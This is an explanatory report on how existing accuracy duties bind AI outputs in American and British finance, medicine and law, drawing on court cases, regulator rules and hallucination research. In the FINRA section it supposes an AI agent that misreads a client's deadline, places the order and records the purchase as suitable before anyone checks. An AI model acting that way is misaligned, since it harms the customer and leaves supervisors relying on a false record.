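# Accuracy duties that already bind AI outputs in finance, medicine and law

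## What an accuracy duty requires and whom it binds

An accuracy duty is a legal or professional obligation to make sure a statement is true, reliable or fit for its purpose, or to take care in making it. Brokers, doctors, lawyers, lenders and advertisers owed such duties long before language models existed, and they still owe them when software drafts the words. Most countries have no law that requires AI systems to be truthful. The rules that apply to an AI system's answer therefore depend on who offers it, to whom and for what purpose.

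Suppose an AI system wrongly states that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, approved a certain drug for children last year.

In a broker's app, the sentence supports a recommendation to buy the manufacturer's shares. The brokerage needs a reasonable basis for recommending them, and the recommendation has to serve that customer's interests, so a securities regulator can ask what the firm did to check. In a hospital tool, the same sentence leads a doctor to prescribe the drug to a six-year-old. The doctor's liability depends on the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. If the software's maker sells it to guide treatment, the FDA may also regulate it as a medical device.

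When a legal brief includes an AI-written sentence, whoever signs the brief is responsible to the judge for that sentence. Lawyers have a duty of candour to the court, which forbids false statements of law or fact to a judge. US federal court rules also require them to make a reasonable inquiry before signing. A judge can fine the lawyer even if the mistake harmed nobody.

A parent using a free chatbot reads the sentence at home. No licensing body oversees the exchange, and a parent whose child fell ill would have to sue under the general law of negligence or defective products, with an uncertain outcome. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a similar pending suit in California against OpenAI, by a man who alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism.

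### Why language models produce fluent false statements

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. As *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains, it predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts, so a fluent and confident answer can still be wrong. Researchers call a false or invented output presented as fact a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed that such errors arise even when the training text contains no falsehoods. A model can learn spelling and grammar from recurring patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that never met the date in training can only guess. Their proof relies on the fact that a model that assigns probabilities to sentences can also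 be used to classify them as valid or invalid. Apart from correction terms that are small in the cases of interest, the rate at which the model writes errors is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify sentences. In a simplified setting, they also derive a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about country capitals, which appear often in the training text.

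Later stages of training remove many of these errors, but the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Most give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likens this to a multiple-choice exam, in which a wild guess may earn a mark but a blank never does. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer alongside each question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold drops to 50%. They leave the size of the penalty open because the harm from an error varies widely with context. A made-up meaning for an acronym, for example, does less harm than a wrong figure for an elevator's weight limit.

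Current models still make mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields that include law, health and business, and the most accurate model on it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. The lowest hallucination rate among the leading models is 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4. This rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model failed to get right, so a model can score well by declining often, and the rate does not give the chance that any one answer is false. Because no provider can promise an error-free model, a rule that treated every false sentence as a breach would put every provider in breach.

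### Five kinds of duty

Few accuracy duties go that far. Accuracy duties differ in what counts as a breach, and most of the rules that apply to AI output fall into five kinds.

- A duty of truth requires that the statement be true, and in its strict form the speaker's care is no excuse. When a US lender gives its reasons for refusing a loan, they must be the reasons that actually led to the refusal.
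- Suitability requires that a recommendation fit the circumstances of the person who receives it. A broker may not steer a customer who needs her savings next year into a volatile share fund.
- Substantiation requires adequate evidence for a claim before anyone makes it. A company that advertises its software as the equal of a human lawyer needs test results to that effect before the advertisement runs.
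- A duty of reasonable care requires the precautions that a competent person in the same position would take. An airline must take reasonable care that the fare rules on its website are correct, including those that its chatbot recites.
- A duty of human review requires that a person check the output. A Texas practitioner who uses AI to help with a diagnosis must review the records that the AI creates.

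Only the duty of truth is judged solely by whether a statement is true. A company that advertises a claim without evidence breaches the substantiation duty even if later tests confirm the claim, and a doctor who signs an AI-written record without reading it breaches the review duty even if the record is entirely accurate.

A true statement can also be unsuitable. Say that an app informs a 78-year-old widow that a technology fund has gained 14% a year over the past decade, and recommends that she move her savings into it. The figure is correct. She will need the money within months to pay for a care home, a fall in the market would leave her short, and the recommendation is therefore a breach. (American brokers work under detailed rules on this point.)

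Conversely, a statement can be false without breaching a duty, as in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it wrongly stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued for defamation and lost before trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the test under Georgia law is whether a reader could reasonably have understood the statement as describing actual facts. The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not, because Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things and had repeatedly been warned about this.

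Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a product it knew would hallucinate. The judge replied that this would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault, in passages quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Under such a rule, a developer could not run a language model at all, however much care it took. To show negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short, but he offered none.

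The case may be a poor guide to other disputes. Riehl recognised the error within 90 minutes, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage and did not answer the testimony of OpenAI's expert. Goldman thinks that such a weak claim offers only limited lessons. He also finds the reasoning awkward, because if industry practice sets the standard of care, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets its own.

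Evidence of care also mattered in a Canadian case about an airline's chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had submitted nothing about the nature of the system. McCarthy Tétrault's commentary on the ruling, also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), suggests that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. A company that keeps records of its testing may therefore avoid liability for a false statement that would leave a less careful company liable.

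### Providers, deployers, professionals and users

All of these duties fall on people and firms, not on the AI system, which cannot pay damages or lose a licence. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the same view of defamation by language models. It argues that a person is responsible for a mistake whether it began as a mental slip or in the careless design or operation of a machine under her control, and that the law needs no new category to hold her responsible.

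It is harder to determine which person or firm the duty binds. A provider, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, develops an AI system and makes it available. A deployer is a firm or professional that uses the system in its own work or offers it to customers, such as a brokerage that builds its app on an OpenAI model. One company can be both, as an airline would be if it developed its own chatbot.

Most of the older duties fall on deployers, because deployers deal with the client, the patient or the court. Professionals also have their own duties, in addition to their employer's. A doctor or lawyer is personally licensed and cannot transfer the responsibility that comes with the licence to a software vendor. A contract between provider and deployer may settle which of them ultimately pays for an error, but it does not release the doctor from her duty to the patient.

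Providers face more legal risk when they market a system for a regulated purpose or make claims about it in advertising. When they merely let the public ask questions, injured readers have little basis for a claim under American negligence law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 federal appeal decision, readers fell gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild ones to eat. They sued the publisher and lost. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) places the decision in a long line of similar ones and cites the legal scholar Jane Bambauer's explanation that nobody owes strangers a general duty to publish accurate information. However, some courts have found liability for negligent misstatements of objective, verifiable fact, and it is unclear whether judges will treat a chatbot's answer to one person's question like a printed book.

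A person described by the false statement can separately sue the provider for defamation, but American law on such claims remains unsettled after *Walters*. In July 2026 Google failed to get a similar suit dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

Users, the people who ask the questions and read the answers, owe few accuracy duties, but providers try to impose one by contract. Under OpenAI's terms, quoted in a comment on *Walters* by AEI, a Washington think tank, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy" and should not treat it as their only source of truth. Courts disagree about how much such warnings protect a company. The Georgia judge gave them considerable weight, but the Canadian tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of an airline's website against another.

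A Munich court was firmer still on 28 May 2026, when it held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The overviews had tied Munich publishers to subscription traps and fraud, partly by confusing them with disreputable companies. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports Google's defence that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this, finding that the overview read as a complete statement and carried no warning that it might be unreliable. German law has long spared ordinary search engines from liability until someone notifies them of a manifest infringement. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court withheld this protection because an overview composes new assertions rather than listing other people's pages, and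 some of those assertions appear in none of the pages.

The facts partly explain the contrast with the Georgia case. Riehl knew ChatGPT's failings and did not believe the answer, whereas any member of the public who typed in the publishers' name might believe what it said about them. The publishers also asked for an order to stop the false claims, which is a smaller demand on a company than damages.

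### Which rules are binding

Accuracy duties come from four kinds of sources, which differ in force. Statutes and the regulations that agencies issue under them bind everyone within their scope.

A regulator's guidance is generally not legally binding. It explains how the agency interprets the law and what it is likely to enforce, and a firm may comply another way if it can defend its choice. The FDA labels its guidance documents "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". In the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, R marks a binding rule and G marks guidance. Firms tend to follow guidance anyway because departing from it invites questions.

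A professional code becomes binding when a body with power over licences adopts it. The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, for example, have no force until a state adopts a version of them, usually through its highest court. A lawyer who breaks the adopted version can lose the right to practise. Ethics opinions that interpret the rules are mostly advisory.

Court-made liability, which includes negligence and much of defamation in common-law countries, is binding law, but a single ruling may settle little beyond the dispute itself. That caution applies to every AI case above. *Walters* came from a trial court and *Moffatt* from a small-claims tribunal, and neither decision binds other courts. Google has said it will appeal the Munich ruling. Vetrugno sees convergence in three more German decisions, from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, that point the same way under different statutes.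 Germany's Federal Court of Justice has not yet ruled, but it could if the Hamm case reaches it on appeal.

Many of the strictest duties apply only inside a regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not. An agency can demand records, order changes or withdraw permission inside the perimeter before anyone has proved harm, whereas outside it general consumer and liability law still applies but the injured person often has to bring the case. A service usually falls inside because of its activity or its maker's purpose, and the accuracy of its answers has little to do with it. The status of medical software, for example, depends on its intended use, which is the purpose its maker gives it through claims and design. The same model can therefore need clearance when a vendor sells it to hospitals for reading scans, but not when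 it is part of a general-purpose chatbot, which answers questions on any subject and is not sold for one regulated task. A parent who consults the chatbot about a child at home has fewer rules to rely on than a hospital patient, even though no doctor checks the answer.

Lawmakers could keep standards of this kind, which vary with the setting, or add a single duty that covers every subject. *Truthful AI* (2021) described both options, with tiered standards that are stricter for AI that gives legal information than for AI that recommends television shows, and a minimum standard for all commercial uses. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found the existing duties limited and sector-specific, according to The Royal Society's summary, *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*. They proposed a general duty of truthfulness for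 providers. Participants in a policy roundtable, *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), preferred that policymakers look at risks sector by sector.

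## Investment recommendations made with AI by American brokers and advisers

American securities regulation applies the sector-by-sector approach extensively, and its standard for recommendations is largely how well they fit the customer. Two kinds of firm make these recommendations. A broker carries out customers' trades, often for a commission, and may also recommend investments. An investment adviser charges for the advice itself, often as a yearly percentage of the client's savings. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, regulates brokers and the larger advisers. Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body supervised by the SEC. FINRA oversees about 3,184 firms with more than 639,000 registered representatives, according to figures in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora,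 2026).

Suppose a 70-year-old with $80,000 in a brokerage account tells the broker's AI assistant that she will need the money in two years to buy a place in a retirement community. The assistant recommends a leveraged fund, which aims to return twice the daily gain or loss of a large share index. It correctly states that the fund gained 48% last year, that it charges 0.9% a year and that she can sell on any trading day.

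The fund doubles the index's movement each day and resets the next morning, so over longer periods its return can differ greatly from twice the index's. If the index falls 5% one day and recovers fully the next, which takes a rise of 5.26%, the fund falls 10% and then gains 10.53%, ending at 99.47% of its starting value. After 20 repetitions of this pattern, the index is back where it began, but the fund has lost about 10%. In a long market decline she would lose much more and have little time to wait for a recovery.

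### Regulation Best Interest

The SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019. It applies when a broker recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer, meaning a person who will use the recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes.

The regulation does not define a recommendation. The SEC asks whether an investor could reasonably see the message as a call to action and whether it would influence her to trade a particular security. The more closely a message is tailored to one person, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. A general explanation of leveraged funds probably would not count, but naming one fund to a customer who has just described her plans almost certainly would, whether a person or a program chose the words. If she had picked the fund herself and used the app only to place the order, the regulation would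 not apply.

When Regulation Best Interest applies, the broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without putting its own interests ahead of the customer's. The regulation divides this duty into four obligations: disclosure, care, conflict of interest and compliance.

Under the disclosure obligation, the broker must give the customer the material facts about its fees, services and conflicts of interest in writing, no later than when it makes the recommendation. Documents she received on opening the account may cover most of this. Disclosure alone does not satisfy the care obligation, so accurate risk warnings would not make the recommendation compliant.

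The care obligation requires reasonable diligence, care and skill. It has three parts.

- **Reasonable basis.** The broker must understand the fund's risks, rewards and costs, and must reasonably believe that it could be in the best interest of at least some retail customers. A leveraged fund might pass, since some experienced traders use one for a single day's bet. But somebody at the firm has to have studied the product, and a fluent description by a language model does not show that anybody did.
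- **The particular customer.** The broker must reasonably believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest, given her investment profile. The profile includes her age, other investments, financial needs, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk. This is where the recommendation fails.
- **A series of trades.** Recommended trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each looks reasonable alone. A single purchase raises no such problem. It would arise if the assistant urged her to trade in and out of the fund every week and the costs ate into her savings.

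The broker should also consider reasonably available alternatives, such as a two-year Treasury note, which would repay her at about the time she needs the money.

FINRA warned in 2009, in Regulatory Notice 09-31, that leveraged funds that reset daily are typically unsuitable for retail investors who plan to hold them for longer than one trading session, particularly in volatile markets. In 2012 it ordered Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Wells Fargo to pay a total of $9.1 million over their sales of leveraged and inverse funds. (An inverse fund gains when its index falls.) Neither action involved AI, but a broker whose AI assistant recommended such a fund could hardly argue that the risk was unknown.

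The conflict-of-interest obligation is harder to apply to AI. If the broker's parent company runs the fund and the developers tuned the assistant to favour the group's own products, the broker must have written policies to identify such conflicts and at least disclose them. The firm must also mitigate, and sometimes eliminate, incentives that might sway an individual employee, such as a bonus. An assistant earns no bonus and is not a natural person, so this stricter requirement does not obviously cover how its developers tuned it. The broker would still breach the care obligation if the assistant's recommendations put the group's profits ahead of the customer's needs, but the SEC would have to show this from the recommendations themselves.

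Finally, the compliance obligation requires a firm to have written policies and procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the whole regulation. For this assistant, these might include a block on recommending leveraged funds to anyone who needs the money within five years. A firm that released the assistant with no such controls could breach this obligation independently of the others.

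The SEC can prove a breach without showing that the broker meant any harm. The recommendation is judged as of the time it was made, so the fund's later performance does not settle the matter. The saved conversation would be strong evidence because it contains the customer's age, her deadline and the recommendation. It is harder for the customer to bring a case herself, because the SEC has said that the regulation gives investors no new right to sue. She would normally bring a claim against the broker in FINRA's arbitration system.

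### When Rule 2111 still applies

FINRA's older suitability rule, Rule 2111, no longer covers recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, but it still applies to recommendations made to customers outside the SEC's definition of a retail customer. If the assistant recommended the same fund to a small charity that needed its reserves in two years, the broker would be accountable under Rule 2111.

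The rule has a similar three-part structure, but it requires the recommendation to be suitable and lacks the express ban on putting the broker's interests first. A broker also need not assess whether a recommendation suits a particular large institution if the broker reasonably believes that the institution can evaluate the risks, and the institution confirms that it is using its own judgement. A broker might therefore give a pension fund the same true but unhelpful sentences without breaching that part of the rule.

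### The adviser's fiduciary duty

If the 70-year-old's assistant belongs to an investment adviser, the adviser owes her a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which means it must put her interests first. The SEC's 2019 interpretation divides this into a duty of care, which includes giving advice in the client's best interest, and a duty of loyalty, which requires the adviser to disclose conflicts of interest fully and fairly so that the client can give informed consent.

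The recommendation fails under this standard too. Under the same interpretation, leveraged funds, for example, may not be in a retail client's best interest unless she has an identified short-term trading objective. Even then, the adviser would need to monitor the holding daily. In 2017, Morgan Stanley paid an $8 million penalty in an SEC case about inverse funds in advisory clients' accounts. Many of those accounts held the funds for long periods at a loss.

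An adviser's duty also lasts longer than a broker's. A broker's duty generally applies to each recommendation, and the broker need not monitor the investment afterward unless it has agreed to watch the account. An adviser with a continuing relationship must monitor the investment to the extent the adviser and client have agreed. An AI assistant that gave sound advice in January could therefore put the adviser in breach if it fails to act on a June message saying the client needs the money sooner.

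In February 2017 the staff of the SEC's Division of Investment Management issued nonbinding guidance on how automated advisers, often called robo-advisers, could meet their legally binding fiduciary duty. These services use an algorithm to choose a portfolio based on a client's answers to an online questionnaire. The staff wanted firms to explain the algorithm's role and limits to clients, and to ask enough questions to support suitable advice. They suggested that the software flag contradictory answers, as when a client who needs her money in two years chooses the most aggressive portfolio. They also advised firms to test the code before using it and to monitor it afterwards.

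A chat may get more information from a client than a questionnaire does, because she can describe the retirement community in her own words, but it is also harder to test. A conventional robo-adviser gives the same portfolio for the same answers, whereas a language model may respond differently to two versions of the same question, or fail to account for a date the client mentioned forty messages earlier.

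SEC examiners, who inspect firms and can refer problems to the enforcement staff, planned in fiscal 2026 to assess whether automated tools produced advice consistent with investors' profiles, according to Paul Hastings' *SEC Division of Examinations Announces 2026 Priorities*. The fiscal 2027 priorities, which the SEC published on 23 October 2026, nearly describe the 70-year-old's case. Almazora reports that examiners will check whether a product's liquidity, volatility, time horizon and costs fit the adviser's client. They will give extra attention to inverse funds, to funds that track a single company's shares and, when examining brokers, to recommendations made to older investors.

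### When the assistant misstates a past return

Suppose the assistant also writes that the fund gained 68% last year, when it actually gained 48%. The recommendation was already unsuitable, and the false figure adds a separate breach that would remain even if the fund suited her.

FINRA Rule 2210 governs brokers' communications with the public. These must be fair and balanced and give the reader a sound basis for evaluating the facts. The rule also forbids any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading statement or claim", with no exception for firms that took care or warned customers about AI errors. This comes close to a strict duty of truth, though FINRA can consider a firm's precautions when it sets a penalty.

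How much checking a message needs before it is sent depends on how many people receive it. A written message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication under the rule, and a qualified supervisor generally has to approve it before use. A message to fewer people is correspondence, which the firm can supervise by reviewing samples afterwards. FINRA's 2024 answers to questions about advertising confirm that a chatbot's messages can fall into either category. A reply that the model composes for one customer looks like correspondence. A stock paragraph about the fund that the assistant sends to hundreds of people looks like a retail communication, so a supervisor would generally have had to approve the figure of 68% first, and nobody did.

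Rule 2210 has also long restricted predictions of future returns. On 22 October 2026, the SEC approved a FINRA amendment that lets brokers present targeted and projected returns (Mark, 2026, *SEC clears landmark FINRA marketing rule today allowing projected investment returns*).

Advisers' advertisements are subject to a separate Marketing Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2020. It forbids untrue statements of material fact. It also forbids an adviser from making a material factual claim unless the adviser reasonably believes it could substantiate the claim if the SEC asked. An adviser that could not trace the 68% to any record would have difficulty meeting either requirement.

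The rule covers only advertisements, and a one-to-one reply to an existing client often does not count as one. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said that algorithm-based messages nominally addressed to one person can still be advertisements if they in fact reach many investors. It is unclear whether an answer that a model writes afresh for each client counts as an advertisement. An adviser would gain little by arguing that it does not, because the Advisers Act separately prohibits misleading clients, and for some violations the SEC needs to prove only negligence.

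### Testing, logs and supervision

In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it from a vendor. The notice created no new obligations. FINRA acknowledged concerns about accuracy, privacy and bias. If a firm relies on generative AI to supervise its business, FINRA expects the firm's procedures to address the model's reliability and accuracy.

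In its 2026 oversight report, an annual guide to what it has seen at member firms, published in December 2025, FINRA (2025) gave two examples of hallucinations that matter for recommendations: a model may misinterpret a rule, or it may get client or market data wrong. FINRA suggested that firms test a model's accuracy and reliability, and keep monitoring its prompts and answers after release. Firms might log both, record which model version was in use and when, and have people check the output regularly for errors.

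Such records would help with the 70-year-old's complaint. A log could show whether the assistant ever received her deadline, and the version history could show whether an update had removed a safeguard. But the report only lists practices that firms may want to consider, and it states that it creates no new requirements. The binding duty comes from Rule 3110, which requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. Separate SEC record-keeping rules require brokers to retain their business communications with customers, so the broker would have to keep the assistant's messages to her. Those rules are less clear about the hidden instructions and discarded drafts behind each message.

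In late 2025 most brokers were not using AI to recommend investments. FINRA found that they had concentrated on internal efficiency, and their most common use was summarising documents and extracting information from them. FINRA included personalised recommendations in its list of 14 types of use, but did not give the number of firms that had tried them.

FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that 25% of member firms now say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA is most concerned about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement and can compound a hallucinated error as they go. An agent that misread the 70-year-old's deadline might choose the fund, place the order and record the purchase as suitable before anyone checked.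 FINRA suggests that firms give agents narrow access to their systems, with no access to trading or payments, and make clear who can shut the agents down. However, InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes some firms' interest in agents that devise trading strategies and execute orders with varying levels of human oversight.

### Cases about claims and cases about advice

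The SEC's best-known AI cases in this field concern what firms said about their AI. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled the first of these cases without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, which included breaches of the Marketing Rule by both firms. Delphia paid $225,000 after telling the public that it used clients' spending and social media data to guide its investments, when it used no such data. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after falsely calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In October 2024 the operators of another adviser, Rimar Capital, agreed to pay $310,000 in penalties over claims that included an AI-driven trading platform.

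Later cases include outright fraud. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports an SEC suit over a supposed AI platform for trading cryptocurrency. The SEC alleges that two shell entities posed as advisers at well-known firms, recruited more than 300 investors through WhatsApp groups and took $12.5 million. Such a case provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of AI advice, because the trading signals were bogus and there was no real AI advice to assess.

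The closest cases on advice itself involve conventional robo-advisers. In 2022 three subsidiaries of Charles Schwab paid $187 million over automated portfolios that held a large share of clients' money in cash. Schwab earned money by lending out the cash, and its analyses showed that the allocation would leave clients worse off under most market conditions. In 2023 Betterment paid $9 million over software that sold losing investments to reduce clients' tax bills. The software scanned some accounts less often than Betterment told clients, and coding errors stopped it from selling some losing investments. More than 25,000 accounts together lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits.

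These sums are far larger than the penalties for exaggerating AI, although Schwab and Betterment were also much bigger businesses. But both cases mainly concerned what the firms had told clients about the software. The SEC did not have to decide whether a particular recommendation suited a particular person, which would be the central issue for the 70-year-old. Her case would depend on rules that regulators have enforced many times against human brokers but that were not tested in these AI cases.

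The SEC's recent priorities don't make clear when such a test might come. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's enforcement chief has named two types of AI-related fraud its lawyers are looking for: the use of AI to deceive people on social media, and companies' failure to disclose their own use of AI properly. None of the five developments in Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) is a case about AI advice. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 348 in fiscal 2026, but notes that the agency still brings cases under Regulation Best Interest.

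Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, reports a law firm's observation that the previous year's priorities stressed what firms said about their AI, while the new ones put more weight on how firms protect themselves against AI-enabled threats such as deepfakes. The new document also calls the technology "super intelligence", the name that a presidential order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use.

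### When an AI agent's answer counts as advice

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics, covering software that brokers and advisers use to predict or guide investors' behaviour. If the software put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosure would not have been enough. The rule would have dealt directly with an assistant tuned to favour its owner's funds. Critics objected that the definition was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets, and that existing duties already covered the harm.

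The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others, leaving Regulation Best Interest and the fiduciary duty unchanged. The proposal dealt with conflicts of interest and would not have set any standard for how often an AI system's statements must be true.

Since then the SEC's staff have been more interested in encouraging new tools. In a speech on 3 February 2026, Brian Daly, director of the Division of Investment Management, imagined retail investors questioning AI agents trained on a fund's documents and getting answers in plain English. Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026) reports that he thought worries about liability were slowing adoption but "should not be insurmountable". He invited firms to propose pilot programmes or request no-action letters, in which the staff state that they will not recommend enforcement if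 a firm does what it has described.

Daly left open whether the output of such agents would count as marketing or investment advice, whether the tools would require registration, and who would be responsible for what they produced, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). He had raised much the same questions two months earlier, according to Regulatory and Compliance's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation Forward Agenda* (2025).

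The classification would decide which standard applies to the leveraged fund. If the 70-year-old asks a fund company's agent whether the fund resets daily, a correct "yes" repeats the fund's documents, and the main concern is whether the answer is true and fairly presented. If she asks whether the fund is right for money she needs in two years, any useful answer must consider her circumstances and starts to look like advice. She could ask both questions within a minute without noticing that the legal standard might have changed. She could also ask a general-purpose chatbot whose provider is neither a broker nor a registered adviser. That provider may not be bound by these duties at all, partly because the Advisers Act excludes publishers of impersonal advice.

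## General-purpose chatbots that answer money questions in Britain

British regulation leaves much the same gap, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of British financial firms, has spent much of 2026 considering what to do about it. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI might change retail financial services by 2030. The FCA published his report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), on 6 July. The Mills Review, as it is generally called, drew on 140 written submissions and a consumer survey, and gave much attention to chatbots that answer money questions, although the FCA does not regulate them.

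Take a man of 58 in Leeds who earns £30,000 a year and has £60,000 in an old personal pension. He asks an AI assistant whether he should cash it in. The law allows him to, and a quarter of the money, £15,000, would be free of tax. The other £45,000 would count as income on top of his salary. More than half of it would fall into the 40% tax band, and he would pay about £13,900 in tax. If he took £15,000 a year for four years instead, a quarter of each instalment would be tax-free, the rest would stay in the 20% band, and he would pay about £9,000 in all. (Both figures assume that his salary and the tax bands stay the same, and ignore any growth in the fund.)

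"You can take the whole pot now, and the first 25% is tax-free" is therefore a true answer that could cost him almost £5,000.

### What his pension company would owe him

If the assistant belongs to the customer's FCA-authorised pension company, the company must ensure that its messages are fair, clear and not misleading. The answer above probably fails, because it leaves out the tax on the other three-quarters. The FCA can act on a misleading message even if the company took care, but under the FCA's handbook the customer cannot sue over a breach of this rule if the company took reasonable steps to comply.

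The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, goes further by requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and supporting customers in pursuing their financial objectives. As well as approving the assistant's wording, the company has to check whether customers understand the answers and monitor what happens to them afterwards. If hundreds of people emptied their pensions after a chat and then got unexpected tax bills, the FCA would want to know why the company had not noticed.

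Mills thinks the Consumer Duty is straightforward to apply when AI helps people decide. He expects it to be harder to apply once software makes thousands of small decisions for a customer, because it is then unclear what the customer has understood. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself.

If the assistant makes a personal recommendation, it must also be suitable. The company has to find out about the man's finances, objectives and knowledge of investments, much as an American broker must under the best-interest rules. Telling someone on his salary to "cash it in" would be hard to defend unless he urgently needed the whole sum this year.

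When a regulated firm's chatbot gives a customer wrong information, the customer can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. If the firm has gone bust, the customer may have a claim on the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. This applies even if an outside developer built the model, because the Financial Conduct Authority holds firms responsible for AI services that third parties supply, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

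### Guidance, advice and targeted support

Authorised firms have long had to choose between giving guidance and giving regulated advice. Guidance provides information or narrows down the options without telling a customer which one to take, while regulated advice makes a personal recommendation based on the customer's circumstances. Explaining how withdrawals are taxed is guidance, but telling someone to withdraw £15,000 this year and leave the rest invested is advice. Full advice is often expensive, and only about 9% of consumers get it.

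Targeted support, which began in April 2026, falls between the two. It lets authorised firms make suggestions to groups of customers with common characteristics. The pension company might, for example, define a group of people who are still working and want to withdraw a pot large enough to push them into the 40% tax band. It could then suggest that everyone in the group consider spreading the withdrawal over several tax years. The man in Leeds would get a suggestion suited to people like him, without anyone having checked his individual circumstances.

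This arrangement is hard to apply to a chat. A customer may mention in passing that he is seriously ill, or that his wife has a large pension. A language model can use those details, but the more closely the company's assistant tailors its answer to them, the closer it comes to giving full advice, which is subject to the suitability rules. Regulated firms told Mills that they cannot offer the personalised support that chatbots outside the regulatory perimeter already give.

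### The same question in a general-purpose chatbot

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) states in its March 2026 perimeter report that people who use general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, are not receiving regulated advice. It warns that the answers can be misleading or out of date. A model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice probably falls within the FCA's remit.

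On that view, the position is as follows.

| Duty or protection | Pension company's assistant | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, clear and not misleading | Applies | FCA rule does not apply; general consumer law may |
| Consumer Duty | Applies | Does not apply |
| Suitability | Applies to a personal recommendation | Does not apply |
| Financial Ombudsman Service | Available | Not available |
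| FSCS | Available for qualifying claims if the firm fails | Not available |

The duties bind only firms that need the FCA's authorisation, and a company needs it only if it carries on a regulated activity by way of business. Whether they apply to a chatbot provider therefore depends on whether it is carrying on such an activity when its model produces an answer telling a user what to do with their pension.

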